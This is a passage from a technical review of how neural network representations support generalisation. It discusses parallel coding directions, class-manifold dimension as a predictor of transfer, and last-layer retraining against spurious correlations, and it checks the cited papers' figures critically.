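If the interaction in the worked example is stronger than the shape signal, the parallelism score becomes negative. With $a = 1$ and $g = 2$, the score is $-0.6$, and a probe fitted to red inputs misclassifies more than 99% of blue ones. Blue inputs still differ by shape along the probe's axis, but in the opposite direction, so swapping the probe's two answers would make it classify almost all of them correctly.

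In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) found a reversal of this kind. They recorded 726 neurons in 21 epilepsy patients who used a joystick to chase moving targets, the "prey", across a screen. In many trials, the patient chased one of two prey. They fitted a probe to tell from the neurons' activity whether the patient's own marker was on the left or the right, then applied it to the activity that represented the position of each prey.

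| Probe fitted to the position of | Tested on | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient's own marker | Chased prey | 73% |
| Patient's own marker | Ignored prey | 32% |
| Chased prey | Ignored prey | 26% |
| Patient's gaze | Chased prey | 62% |
| Patient's gaze | Ignored prey | 44% (not significant) |

The 32% and 26% results were much too low to be due to chance. Chericoni and colleagues conclude that the brain represents the ignored prey on the same axis as the other two, but in the opposite direction. The 44% result, by contrast, is consistent with an axis unrelated to the one the probe uses.

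Chericoni and colleagues count the reversed cases as generalisation, which stretches the term. A reversed axis shows that the two codes are related, but a brain area that read "left" off this axis would be wrong about the ignored prey unless it also had information about which prey the signal referred to. The reversal may also come partly from how people play, since a player's marker closes in on the prey it chases and may often leave the other on the opposite side of the screen. They used a statistical model to separate the correlated positions, but if the separation was incomplete, part of the pattern would come from the movements themselves.

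Some low scores are a by-product of parallel coding directions. If shape and colour both have perfectly parallel directions, a probe for "red square or blue circle" that is trained only on red inputs learns to detect squares. It then gives the wrong answer on blue inputs, where it should detect circles. A researcher who tests every possible split, as Bernardi and colleagues did, should therefore expect some scores well below 50%.

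### Many tasks, separate contexts and the shape of the code

Parallel directions don't appear in every trained network. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, looked for the conditions that produce them. They described each input by five independent variables, then scrambled these into activity that filled nearly 200 dimensions. After this scrambling, a probe fitted to one half of the range did badly on the other half. A network had to answer several yes-or-no questions at once from the scrambled input. Each question divided the five-dimensional space with a flat, randomly placed boundary.

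When the network learned only one question, the layer before the output collapsed the inputs almost onto a line and kept little except the answer. With more questions than variables, the layer represented the five variables in abstract form. With eight questions, probes fitted to one half of the space exceeded 90% accuracy on the other half. A linear readout of a variable's exact value, which is a stricter test, reached an $R^2$ of 0.8 with nine questions.

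The output layer computes weighted sums, so training favours hidden activity from which weighted sums can produce all the answers. Ten questions about five variables have answers that vary mainly along five shared directions. Strengthening those directions helps with every question, which is more efficient than learning a separate solution for each.

This account predicts that networks won't develop an abstract code when the questions share no structure, and Johnston and Fusi confirmed it. They divided the space into a grid and assigned each cell "yes" or "no" at random. Networks trained only on these grid questions did not develop an abstract code for the five variables. But when the training also included 15 questions with flat boundaries, the code stayed strongly abstract even with more than 45 grid questions.

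The five variables varied independently in the data for all of these networks, so no variable could serve as a shortcut for another. The experiments show how a network can learn to separate properties that already vary independently in its data. They also suggest that a classifier trained to give a single label, such as "square" or "circle", is unlikely to have an abstract code for any other property.

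Sometimes a network shouldn't have parallel directions. Suppose the right response to a ripe fruit depends on whether you want to eat it today or next week. If ripeness has the same direction in both contexts, a linear output layer can't give opposite answers. In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2024) trained networks on problems like this one and found three solutions. Some networks formed specialised subpopulations, each active in one context and nearly silent in the other. Others used the same units in both contexts but kept each context's activity in a separate subspace. The rest mixed everything together without a clear structure.

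The network's solution depended heavily on its input. When the input already had a separate direction for each variable, subpopulations of specialised units formed regardless of how many tasks the network had to learn. When the input was scrambled, the network formed separate subspaces if it had many tasks and an unstructured code if it had few. Specialised units therefore reflect a layer's input as much as what the layer has learned.

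A code that uses separate subspaces is a rotation of one that uses separate subpopulations, so the two can have the same parallelism score and support the same linear readouts. They would still differ sharply in their number of specialised units, which matters for the dispute with those who look for selective units. Johnston and Fusi report that modular codes are abstract and help networks learn new tasks quickly. They also found that success on entirely new stimuli improved with better-separated inputs but depended little on the number of tasks, while learning a new task within a known context showed the opposite pattern, so transfer to new inputs and transfer to new tasks need separate tests.

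The response function of the units also matters. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which tanh units, whose output levels off at both ends, often gave more abstract codes than ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. Their theory could explain this, since it predicts that codes in ReLU networks depend more on the geometry of the inputs and less on that of the target answers. They also prove that, for the two response functions they analysed, the score is lower after a unit applies its function than just before. Two researchers could therefore get different scores from the same layer by recording it at slightly different points. In brains, learning also makes a difference. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that, by the end of training, a probe for context carried over robustly to a second set of stimuli.

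### Parallelism and success on unseen combinations

None of the results so far compares the score with a network's answers on combinations it was not trained on. In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) proposed that the two are linked in people who follow instructions made up of several rules. They argue that if changing the logical rule has the same effect on brain activity under every sensory rule, then what a person learns about the logical rule in one combination carries over to the others.

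del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025), in *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, tested the link in an artificial network. Their model received a picture of three to ten simple objects with a partly masked description, and had to fill in a missing shape, colour, material or size. In training, cubes appeared in only some colours and cylinders in only some, while spheres appeared in all of them. The test then paired cubes and cylinders with the colours that each had lacked.

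With eight colours, the model named shapes accurately on familiar combinations, but its accuracy dropped by 99 percentage points, to near zero, on new ones. Guessing among three shapes would have given 33%, so the model was probably using a shortcut, naming whichever shape had gone with that colour in training. It had learned to predict four properties, so training on several tasks isn't enough to prevent this when the data tie two properties together. More data of the same kind made accuracy on new combinations slightly worse.

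When del Río and colleagues raised the number of colours from 8 to 216, accuracy on new combinations rose by up to 89 points. A model trained on 216 colours with a quarter of the images still far outperformed the original 8-colour model. Randomly shifting the hues during training raised accuracy by up to 15 points. The team also varied how many colours cubes and cylinders had in common, and measured how much information an object's colour gave about its shape. Accuracy on new combinations tended to fall as this measure rose, with a correlation of $-0.79$. At similar levels of the measure, models trained on more colours still did better.

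The parallelism score compared the change in a model's internal activity from a red cylinder to a red cube with the change from a green cylinder to a green cube, and so on for 3,500 sets of objects. Across models trained on different data, the score had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on new combinations. It was also higher in models trained on data where colour and shape were less closely linked.

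This is the most direct support for the view, because it measures the model's own accuracy on combinations that were new to it. A correlation of 0.73 accounts for about half of the variation between models, so a high score is informative but far from decisive. The experiment also can't show that parallel directions caused the success, because the researchers changed the data, and both the geometry and the accuracy changed with it. They measured the score on the vector that the model uses to represent an object's shape. If the answer comes almost directly from that vector, any model that names shapes correctly in every colour will tend to have parallel directions there, however it found the answer.

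In the same results, however, the strength of the association between colour and shape in the training data predicted failure about as well as the model's internal geometry did, although the two correlations with failure may not cover exactly the same models. The results also don't clearly favour parallelism over selectivity, because single dimensions of the shape vectors also became more specialised for one property as the number of colours grew.

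### The conditions that the test requires

An engineer who has only red squares and blue circles can't compute the parallelism score. The score compares at least two coding directions, and these data give only one, from the average blue circle to the average red square. The engineer can't test cross-condition generalisation either, because leaving out one of the two conditions removes one side of the classification.

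Splitting the images by another property, such as size, doesn't solve this. The engineer could compare the step between large red squares and large blue circles with the step between small ones, and might well find a score close to 1. The two steps would be parallel whether they followed shape, colour or a mixture of both, so a high score shows only that the direction doesn't depend on size.

The test is possible when the correlation is incomplete, as it often is. If 5% of squares are blue and 5% of circles are red, all four combinations of shape and colour are present, and a few dozen of the rare images may be enough to estimate their averages. But these images need correct labels for both shape and colour, so someone must already suspect colour. In a photograph with hundreds of unlisted properties, a researcher can check only the ones that come to mind.

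Even a perfect parallelism score doesn't determine which rule the network uses. In the two-unit layer, a probe fitted only to red squares and blue circles relied on colour, although shape had a score of 1. In the worked example with no interaction, such a probe has the direction $a\,e_1 + b\,e_2$. On blue squares and red circles, the shape and colour parts of this sum favour opposite labels, and the stronger part determines the probe's answer. If the colour signal is twice as strong as the shape signal ($a = 1$, $b = 2$, with the same noise as before), the probe gets the shape wrong in more than 99% of these images. The outcome depends on the ratio of $a$ to $b$, but the parallelism score for shape doesn't contain $b$.

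Once an engineer has labelled examples of all four conditions, the geometry is most useful for deciding which further examples to label. If the score for shape is high across the colours tested, labelled examples in one or two colours will probably be enough to fit a new output layer that works in the others. If the score is near zero, each colour may need its own labelled examples.

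## The view that transferable features leave varied class representations

The tests of parallel directions need labelled images in which the concept appears without the suspected cue, or the cue without the concept. Chou and colleagues (2026) propose a warning sign that engineers can measure on the training classes alone, without such images or a suspected cue. They argue that a network with transferable features keeps a good deal of variety within each class. If training compresses the class manifolds too much, the features will probably work poorly on new classes.

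A network trained to tell dogs from trucks can produce almost the same activity for every dog, whatever its coat, ears or posture, and still answer perfectly. But an engineer who later wants to use the network to tell wolves from foxes needs those differences, and a new output layer can't recover them once the network has discarded them. A network that kept them would score no higher on dogs and trucks, so the ordinary test wouldn't reveal its advantage.

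Some compression of the class representations is unavoidable because the classes have to separate, and earlier studies disagree about whether more compression helps or harms. Chou and colleagues don't claim to know the mechanism. They compare their measures to cholesterol, which researchers linked to heart disease well before they understood the biology behind the link.

### An earlier experiment on how far training reshapes features

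The idea grew out of *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025), which varied a single training setting, how fast a network's inner layers learn compared with its output layer. When the inner layers learn slowly, they stay close to their random starting state, and the output layer uses the features already there. This is called lazy learning. In rich learning, the inner layers change a lot and build features for the task.

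The researchers trained two image networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. As learning became richer, accuracy rose on both ordinary and corrupted CIFAR-10 test images. The accuracy of a linear probe for the classes of CIFAR-100, which the networks had never seen, also rose at first, but it fell sharply when the richness setting was about ten times higher. The networks that did best on CIFAR-10, corrupted or not, were among those that did badly on new classes.

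To explain the drop, the researchers measured the clouds of the new classes. In VGG-11 these clouds had grown wider relative to the distance of their centres from the origin, and in ResNet-18 they had gained dimensions. Both changes make classes harder to separate. But these measurements can only explain the drop afterwards, because they use data that the engineer doesn't have in advance. Chou and colleagues suggested that the training data alone might eventually be enough to predict the drop, and showing this was the aim of the 2026 paper.

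High dimension is a bad sign in one paper and a good sign in the other because the researchers measured different clouds. High dimension in the new classes makes them hard to separate, but in the training classes it suggests that the network has kept features it didn't strictly need.

### Counting the units needed to separate two classes

Whether a flat boundary fits between two clouds is a yes-or-no question, and in a well-trained network the answer is nearly always yes. Chou and colleagues therefore use a graded measure. Take a layer of 512 units and replace it with $n$ random mixtures, each a weighted sum of all the units. With many mixtures a flat boundary will almost certainly still separate the classes, and with very few it probably won't. The critical number of units, $N_{\text{crit}}$, is the smallest $n$ at which the separation survives at least half the time. A low value means that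 the classes are well apart. It depends on four quantities:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1+R^{-2})}$$

$P$ is the number of classes compared. Chou and colleagues analyse two at a time, so here $P=2$.

$D$, $R$ and $\Psi$ describe the clouds, but give some points more weight than others. For a boundary between squares and circles, a typical square matters less than one that lies close to the circles. The researchers draw many random directions and, for each, calculate which point in each cloud matters most for separation. These anchor points may be weighted averages of several images. They act like the support vectors in a support vector machine, a standard classifier whose boundary depends only on the examples closest to it. Unlike in a support vector machine, the result is averaged over the many random directions.

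The effective dimension $D$ is roughly the number of directions in which the anchor points vary. A cloud that spreads evenly in ten directions has $D=10$. $D$ is lower when two classes vary along the same directions than when each varies along its own.

The effective radius $R$ is the spread of the anchor points divided by the distance from the cloud's centre to the origin. The factor $1+R^{-2}$ is 1.25 for a wide cloud with $R=2$, 2 for $R=1$, and 5 for a compact cloud with $R=0.5$, so compact clouds need fewer units.

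The effective utility $\Psi$ lies between 0 and 1 and is roughly the share of the remaining difficulty that comes from variation within the classes rather than from the positions of their centres. To see why the formula needs it, suppose training shrinks both clouds almost to points, with $D=9$ and $R=0.01$. Without $\Psi$, the formula would give a critical number of about 0.002, which is impossible because a classifier needs at least one number. So $\Psi$ must be below 0.002. Training has kept shrinking clouds that were already small enough, with almost no further gain in separation.

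The formula holds exactly, but only because of how Chou and colleagues define its terms. They calculate three averages over the random directions. The first, $a$, uses the full anchor points, and it equals $N_{\text{crit}}$. The average $b$ uses only the deviations of the anchor points from their class centres, and $c$ uses the same deviations but scales them down according to how far the centres lie from the origin. The definitions are then

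$$D=\frac{b}{P},\qquad 1+R^{-2}=\frac{b}{c},\qquad \Psi=\frac{c}{a}$$

and putting these into the formula leaves $a$. The formula therefore splits one number into three parts and makes no prediction about transfer. Any link between the parts and performance on new classes has to come from experiments.

*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) tests the estimates on pairs of artificial clouds, with 200 points each in 1,000 dimensions, whose true dimension and radius are known. The estimates of $D$ and $R$ rose with the true values, and so did the critical number. The test doesn't include $\Psi$. Chou and colleagues used only 50 images per class, too few to fill out a broad cloud, so a value such as $D=10$ means little except in comparison with values measured the same way.

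### Why the better-separated classes can carry the warning

Two invented networks show how the measures can diverge. Their values of $D$ and $\Psi$ are typical of the large image networks discussed below.

| Network | $D$ | $\Psi$ | $R$ | Critical number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looser clouds | 10 | 0.93 | 1.0 | $20/(0.93\times 2)\approx 10.8$ |
| Tighter clouds | 9 | 0.91 | 0.8 | $18/(0.91\times 2.5625)\approx 7.7$ |

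The network with tighter clouds needs about three fewer units to separate its classes, so it is the better network by separability. Chou and colleagues, however, would take its lower dimension and lower utility as reasons to expect it to do worse on new classes.

Most of its advantage comes from the smaller radius, which would lower the critical number to 8.4 by itself. The drop in dimension lowers it further to about 7.6, and the drop in utility raises it slightly to 7.7. Because the two warning signs change the critical number in opposite directions, nobody could detect the warning from that number alone. Chung and Abbott had pointed out that clouds with different combinations of dimension and radius can be equally separable. For example, with $\Psi=0.93$, clouds with $D=12.8$ and $R=0.8$ have the same critical number as the looser clouds in the table.

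### Networks with similar scores and different transfer

To look for a link with transfer, Chou and colleagues trained networks of nine architectures on CIFAR-10. They used SGD for all nine and AdamW for five of them; both are optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the weights during training. For each combination of architecture and optimiser, they did 48 runs, covering four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random seeds. All the networks they analysed scored above 99% on the training images and between 88% and 95% on the test images. They then measured transfer by fitting a linear probe for the CIFAR-100 classes to the last layer before the output. For two of the architectures, they repeated this with images from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, shrunk to CIFAR size.

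In each of the resulting 16 settings, they correlated probe accuracy with 18 markers, all computed from CIFAR-10. The alternatives to $D$ and $\Psi$ included several other measures of variety. The participation ratio, a standard measure of dimension, counts all points equally. For a cloud with variances $\lambda_i$ along its main axes, it is $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, so variances of 4, 1 and 1 give $36/18=2$. Numerical rank is the number of axes with at least a thousandth of the largest variance. A measure of neural collapse, the shrinking of classes towards single points late in training, compares the spread within classes with the spread between their centres. The table draws on correlations from Chou and colleagues' conference poster.

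| Marker, measured on CIFAR-10 test images | Lowest correlation | Median | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective dimension $D$ | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Effective utility $\Psi$ | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Participation ratio | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Average distance within a class | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Numerical rank | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Spread within classes relative to between | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
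| Effective radius $R$ | −0.93 | −0.33 | 0.38 |
| Entropy of the network's outputs | −0.75 | −0.35 | 0.85 |
| Ordinary test accuracy | −0.96 | −0.11 | 0.76 |

Effective dimension and utility both correlated positively with transfer in every setting. (One sentence on the poster gives the opposite direction, but the poster's own numbers and the paper show that this is a mistake.) Dimension accounted for about 38% to 90% of the variation in probe accuracy, depending on the setting. The correlations were similar when the researchers measured the clouds on training images, so the method doesn't need a held-out set.

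Chou and colleagues describe ordinary accuracy as weakly predictive, but it sometimes correlated strongly with transfer. Among the VGG-19 networks trained with SGD, the correlation was −0.96, so networks with higher ordinary accuracy almost always transferred worse. The correlation was negative in nine settings, all with SGD, and positive in all five with AdamW. However strong it was, an engineer who didn't already know its sign couldn't use ordinary accuracy to predict transfer. The main advantage of $D$ and $\Psi$ is that higher values went with better transfer in every setting.

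The results support variety within classes more clearly than they support this particular formula. The participation ratio did nearly as well as $D$ in most settings and much worse in only two, VGG-19 and EfficientNet-B0 with AdamW. Utility adds little to dimension, since their correlations with transfer never differ by more than 0.08. The abstract of an earlier version of the study, *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry*, mentions only dimension. Compact clouds can still vary in many directions, and a smaller radius usually went with better transfer, so compression itself is not the warning sign.

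The experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Within a setting, the networks differ only in learning rate, weight decay and seed. If a certain learning rate both flattens the clouds and harms transfer in some other way, dimension will predict transfer without causing it. Learning rate is a natural marker to compare with dimension, since the engineer who trained a network knows it, but it isn't among the 18.

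### Choosing between two published versions of a network

A harder test used networks that other people had trained. The software library PyTorch offers many image networks with two sets of trained weights. The newer set is more accurate on ImageNet because of training changes such as more varied image distortions and softened labels. Chou and colleagues took 20 architectures and again used linear probes to see which set transferred better to nine other image collections: pets, flowers, food, wild plants and animals, scenes, cars, textures, aircraft and skin lesions.

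Their rule predicts that one set of weights will do better than another only if it has both higher $D$ and higher $\Psi$, each by more than the combined standard errors of the two measurements. Otherwise it makes no prediction. The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73.02%). Choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right 37.22% of the time.

Some of the losses the rule predicted were large. One small RegNet gained 2.6 points on ImageNet between versions, while its effective dimension fell from 11.35 to 9.19. Its probe accuracy dropped by 13.5 points on cars and 17.4 on aircraft, so the older weights would have provided better features for an aircraft classifier.

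### Checking the comparison with ImageNet accuracy

The two percentages don't seem to cover the same comparisons. The 126 predictions come from 14 pairs of weights on nine datasets. No whole number out of 126 gives 37.22%, but 67 out of 180 does, and all 20 pairs would produce 180 predictions. On the 14 pairs in the paper's table, choosing by ImageNet accuracy is right in 40 of the 126 cases (31.7%), with one tie. Comparing both methods on those 14 pairs would therefore make the markers look slightly better than the published comparison does.

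But ImageNet accuracy is a weak opponent here. Because the newer weights always have the higher ImageNet score, following it means always choosing the newer weights, and on most of these datasets the older ones transfer better. A rule that ignores geometry and always picks the older weights does nearly as well as the markers:

| Pairs in the paper's table | Markers right | Always the older weights | Higher ImageNet accuracy |
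| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight RegNets | 58 of 72 | 58 | 14 |
| MobileNet, ResNet-152, ViT-B | 21 of 27 | 21 | 6 |
| ViT-L | 4 of 9 | 4 | 5 |
| ViT-H | 1 of 9 | 1 | 7 |
| WideResNet | 8 of 9 | 1 | 8 |
| All 14 | 92 of 126 (73.0%) | 85 (67.5%) | 40 (31.7%) |

In 13 of the 14 pairs, the markers favoured the older weights, so the two rules gave the same answer. The entire gain of seven comparisons comes from WideResNet, the only network whose newer weights had the higher dimension. Choosing the newer weights for this network was right in eight of nine cases, but selecting by ImageNet accuracy would have led to the same choice.

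The paper is inconsistent about how many pairs it counted. Its text mentions 15 with a verdict, but its total of 126 cases fits the 14 in the table. The poster also includes a ResNeXt pair, for which the markers were right in five of nine cases. Adding it would make the total 97 of 135, or 71.9%.

The pairs without a verdict offer better evidence for the markers. If 37.22% does stand for 67 of 180, subtracting the 15 known pairs leaves the newer weights with 23 wins in the 45 comparisons from the other five pairs. So the older weights won about 71% of comparisons when the markers favoured them, about half when the markers gave no verdict, and one in nine when the markers favoured the newer weights. We'd expect this pattern if dimension and utility carried real information about transfer. The numbers are small, though, and eight of the 15 pairs are RegNets, which are too closely related to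 count as eight independent confirmations.

The other markers performed about as well as $D$ and $\Psi$ together, and some did slightly better. The measures that Chou and colleagues tried, including participation ratio and neural collapse, were right in 62% to 76% of the comparisons they covered, whether used alone or in pairs. The researchers say they weren't trying to find the best marker. Always choosing the older weights was right 67.5% of the time, which is within the same range.

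### The largest vision transformers

The markers failed badly on two of the three vision transformers. The prediction was right on only one of nine datasets for ViT-H, the largest, and on four for ViT-L. ViT-L had the biggest drops in both dimension (9.56 to 6.49) and utility (0.947 to 0.888) of any pair in the table, so its prediction should have been the safest. Yet its more compressed version was over ten points better on aircraft and nearly eight on wild plants and animals.

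The "older" and "newer" labels don't fit these networks well. For the transformers, Chou and colleagues compared two kinds of weights from one release. Both were first trained on a huge collection of other images. ImageNet training then fitted only the output layer in one kind, leaving the features unchanged, and adjusted the whole network in the other. The pairs therefore test whether a general network loses transferable features when it is specialised on ImageNet, which is quite close to the theory. ViT-B mostly did lose them, and seven of the nine predictions for it were correct. In the two larger networks, specialising reduced variety within classes but usually improved transfer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that losing variety means losing features. Perhaps a very large network can lose some variety without transferring worse, but three networks are too few to establish that.

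Across the 14 pairs, success also depended on the dataset. The older weights did better on flowers in 12 pairs, while the newer weights did better on pets in 11. The pets are breeds of cat and dog, and ImageNet has more than a hundred classes of dog, so the networks had already been trained on similar classes. This fits the account of overspecialised features fairly well, since features tuned closely to ImageNet should help with classes similar to its own and do harm with less similar ones. But it also means that low dimension doesn't predict poor transfer to every new task, so an engineer would have to judge how similar the new classes are to the old ones.

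The warning matters less if the engineer can retrain the whole network. When Chou and colleagues retrained all the weights on flowers or cars, both versions reached similar accuracy, though the version with the older weights sometimes learned faster early on. We'd expect this if training can rebuild features that a frozen network has lost.

### Where the marker doesn't apply

For CIFAR-10 images corrupted with noise, fog or altered contrast, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of performance, though it was not reliable in every case. The correlation with compressed clouds did not hold for these images. These results agree with the 2025 experiment, where richer training helped on corrupted images long after it had begun to harm transfer to new classes. A corrupted image of a dog still belongs to the class "dog", so a network that has discarded everything except the class may handle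 it very well.

Ordinary accuracy often predicts performance under other kinds of shift too, but *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that this positive correlation often results from pooling very different examples. Within the same benchmarks, the study found coherent subsets of images for which better ordinary accuracy did not mean better accuracy under the shift. Chou and colleagues also average their probe accuracy over all classes in a dataset, so a network with a high score could still fail on a particular group of images.

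High effective dimension is a sign of quality only among networks that have learned the training task about equally well. Untrained networks have very high effective dimension and generalise poorly, because they haven't yet compressed anything.

There is also no threshold that holds across architectures. In the ImageNet table, the older MobileNet has the highest dimension, 13.07, and reaches 41.6% on aircraft, while ViT-H has a dimension of 8.32 and reaches 55.2%. A dimension of 9.2 is the lower value in one pair, but in other pairs the better value is only slightly above 9.2. Chou and colleagues therefore recommend the marker only for choosing between sets of weights for the same architecture. An engineer with no other network to compare against learns very little from a network's value of $D$.

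### From poor transfer to shortcuts

Chou and colleagues connect their results to shortcut learning, using the familiar example of a network that recognises cows by the grass around them. They argue that low dimension and utility mean a network relies on fewer features and uses them inefficiently, as we'd expect if it depended on shortcuts. This is an interpretation, since neither the paper nor its appendix describes an experiment in which the researchers planted a shortcut, such as the colour of the squares, and checked whether $D$ and $\Psi$ fell. Their poster leaves a rigorous connection between shortcuts and compressed clouds to future work. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) is more cautious about geometry in general and warns that analysing it may not by itself expose the spurious correlations a model has learned.

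A network can transfer well even if it relies on a shortcut. For example, a network that labels every red object a square may still keep enough information about outlines for a new probe to distinguish triangles from stars.

In the fully confounded example, no marker of this kind could work. Imagine two networks trained only on red squares and blue circles. One has a unit that gives 1 for red and 0 for blue, and the other has a unit that gives 1 for squares and 0 for circles. If their activity is otherwise the same, it is identical for every training image, so their clouds coincide and $D$, $R$, $\Psi$ and any other quantity computed from them are equal. Yet only one of the networks classifies blue squares correctly, while the other gets every one wrong. A marker measured only on training data can distinguish such networks only if the shortcut also affects their activity on those data in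 some other way, for instance because networks that learn an easy cue tend to discard other information.

A few exceptions in the data would change the measurement, but possibly in the wrong direction. Suppose 5% of the squares are blue. A network that codes only shape responds identically to blue and red squares, so colour adds no variation to the class. A network that also codes colour places the blue squares apart from the red ones and close to the blue circles, where the anchor points give them extra weight. This adds a direction of variation to the class and could raise its effective dimension. By this marker, the network that had correctly learned to ignore colour would look more compressed and more worrying than the one that codes it.

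## The objection that a concept can be present but unused

All three views look for signs in a layer's activity, but a network's answers also depend on how the output layer weights that activity. In the earlier two-unit layer, the shape step is $(1,2)$ and the colour step is $(4,-2)$. If the output layer gives the units weights of 1 and 2, a change of shape moves its sum by 5 and a change of colour doesn't move it. With weights of 1 and 0, shape moves the sum by 1 and colour by 4. So one network sorts by shape and the other by colour, although their hidden layers are identical. Because both networks have the same selective units, parallelism score and class manifolds, we can't tell from any measurement of that layer which one will fail on blue squares.

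This objection is hard to answer on logical grounds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, makes the same point about linear probes. A defender can still hope that training prevents unused concepts in practice. Training adjusts the hidden layers and the output layer together, so a concept that the output ignores might never form, or might fade. Finding a concept would then be decent evidence that the network uses it. Experiments show that training prevents unused concepts in some networks but not in others.

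### Replacing only the output layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, distinguished whether a network contains a concept from whether it uses it. They trained a network on data with a shortcut, froze everything except the last layer, and fitted a new last layer to a small set of examples in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Because the features stay the same, a large improvement means that the concept was already there and the old last layer gave it too little weight.

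In one of their tasks, Waterbirds, the network classifies the bird in a picture as a waterbird or a landbird. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on the combination of label and cue (here, bird type and background) that it classifies least accurately.

| Task | Shortcut | Worst group, old last layer | Worst group, new last layer | Average, old and new |
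| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1%, 94.2% |
| CelebA: blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3%, 91.3% |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8%, 82.1% |
| CivilComments: toxic comment or not | Mentions of social groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1%, 87.2% |

On every task, the new last layer beat or came within three points of Group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network with group labels. Average accuracy fell because it weights each group by its share of the training data, and the shortcut helps under that weighting.

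The networks in the table were trained on data with some exceptions to the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained one on a version of Waterbirds with no exceptions. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on birds against plain grey, close to the 94.7% for a network trained without the correlation. However, both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned the bird features before the shortcut.

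A test without such pretraining used images with an easily recognised handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder in the bottom half. When the halves always agreed in training, the network relied on the top half and scored 0% on its worst group. But a probe fitted to balanced images could still read the bottom half accurately if it showed a 7 or 9, or a coat or dress. These networks closely match the toy case, because their activity contains a usable concept that their output doesn't depend on.

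### When the concept is missing

The same test failed when the bottom half showed a photograph of a car or a truck. Kirichenko and colleagues couldn't read this property well from a network that had seen no exceptions, but they could read it once 1% of the training images were exceptions.

Hermann and Lampinen had already found that a network can lose a property it ignores. When shape and colour always went together in training, a probe could afterwards recover colour almost perfectly but shape much less well. In two layers of one network, shape was even harder to recover than before training. In another experiment, an easy property and a hard one each predicted the label some of the time. The network preferred the easy one even when it predicted the label only 80% of the time and the hard one did so 90% of the time. A probe could recover the hard property reliably only when the network was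 using it.

Kirichenko and colleagues accept that such cases exist, but argue that in many practical problems the concept survives because the data contain some exceptions or the concept isn't much harder than the shortcut. This explanation is incomplete, because Hermann and Lampinen's data contained plenty of exceptions and the hard property still disappeared. That property was an exclusive-or, which no weighted sum of the inputs can compute, and they had only 256 training examples. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) also gives a mathematical analysis of a small network that quickly learns the shortcut while its response to the core feature barely changes from its random starting point.

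A test for whether a concept is present also needs a baseline, because a property that is readable after training may owe little to the training, as with number-selective units. Hermann and Lampinen could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained network. On images of large letters made of small ones, a probe of an untrained network identified the letters with over 60% accuracy, against 4.3% for guessing.

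### Later tests of last-layer retraining

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, confirmed on several image and language tasks that ordinary training produces features nearly as good as those from methods designed to resist shortcuts. Architecture and pretraining made a large difference to the quality of the features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to shortcuts.

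Puzzlingly, retraining the last layer also seemed to help even when the new data were as unbalanced as the old. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that the gains came mainly from better balance between the groups, which some methods achieved by giving more weight to examples that the original network got wrong. When the balance was the same as in training, the new last layer did no better than the old one. They had first suspected that training squeezed each class towards an average dominated by its largest group, and that fresh examples escaped this compression, but they found no such compression during normal training on four standard datasets.

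We would expect this result from the toy layer, because a readout fitted to red squares and blue circles will use colour again. This result also means that a failed attempt with unbalanced data doesn't show that the concept is missing.

A probe's result also depends on which layer it is trained on. In *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026), retraining the step that combines features from different parts of an image worked better than retraining the last layer alone. Some useful information was probably present at separate image positions but lost when the original network combined them, so a probe on the last hidden layer would have missed it.

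### A large signal can matter no more than a small one

A network may use two properties equally even when its activity suggests otherwise. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to report two properties of strings of 32 binary digits through separate outputs. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The properties were independent, and the network learned to report both perfectly on new strings.

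The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each property explained. The easy property explained far more, and its share kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, especially while performance on the hard property was improving fastest.

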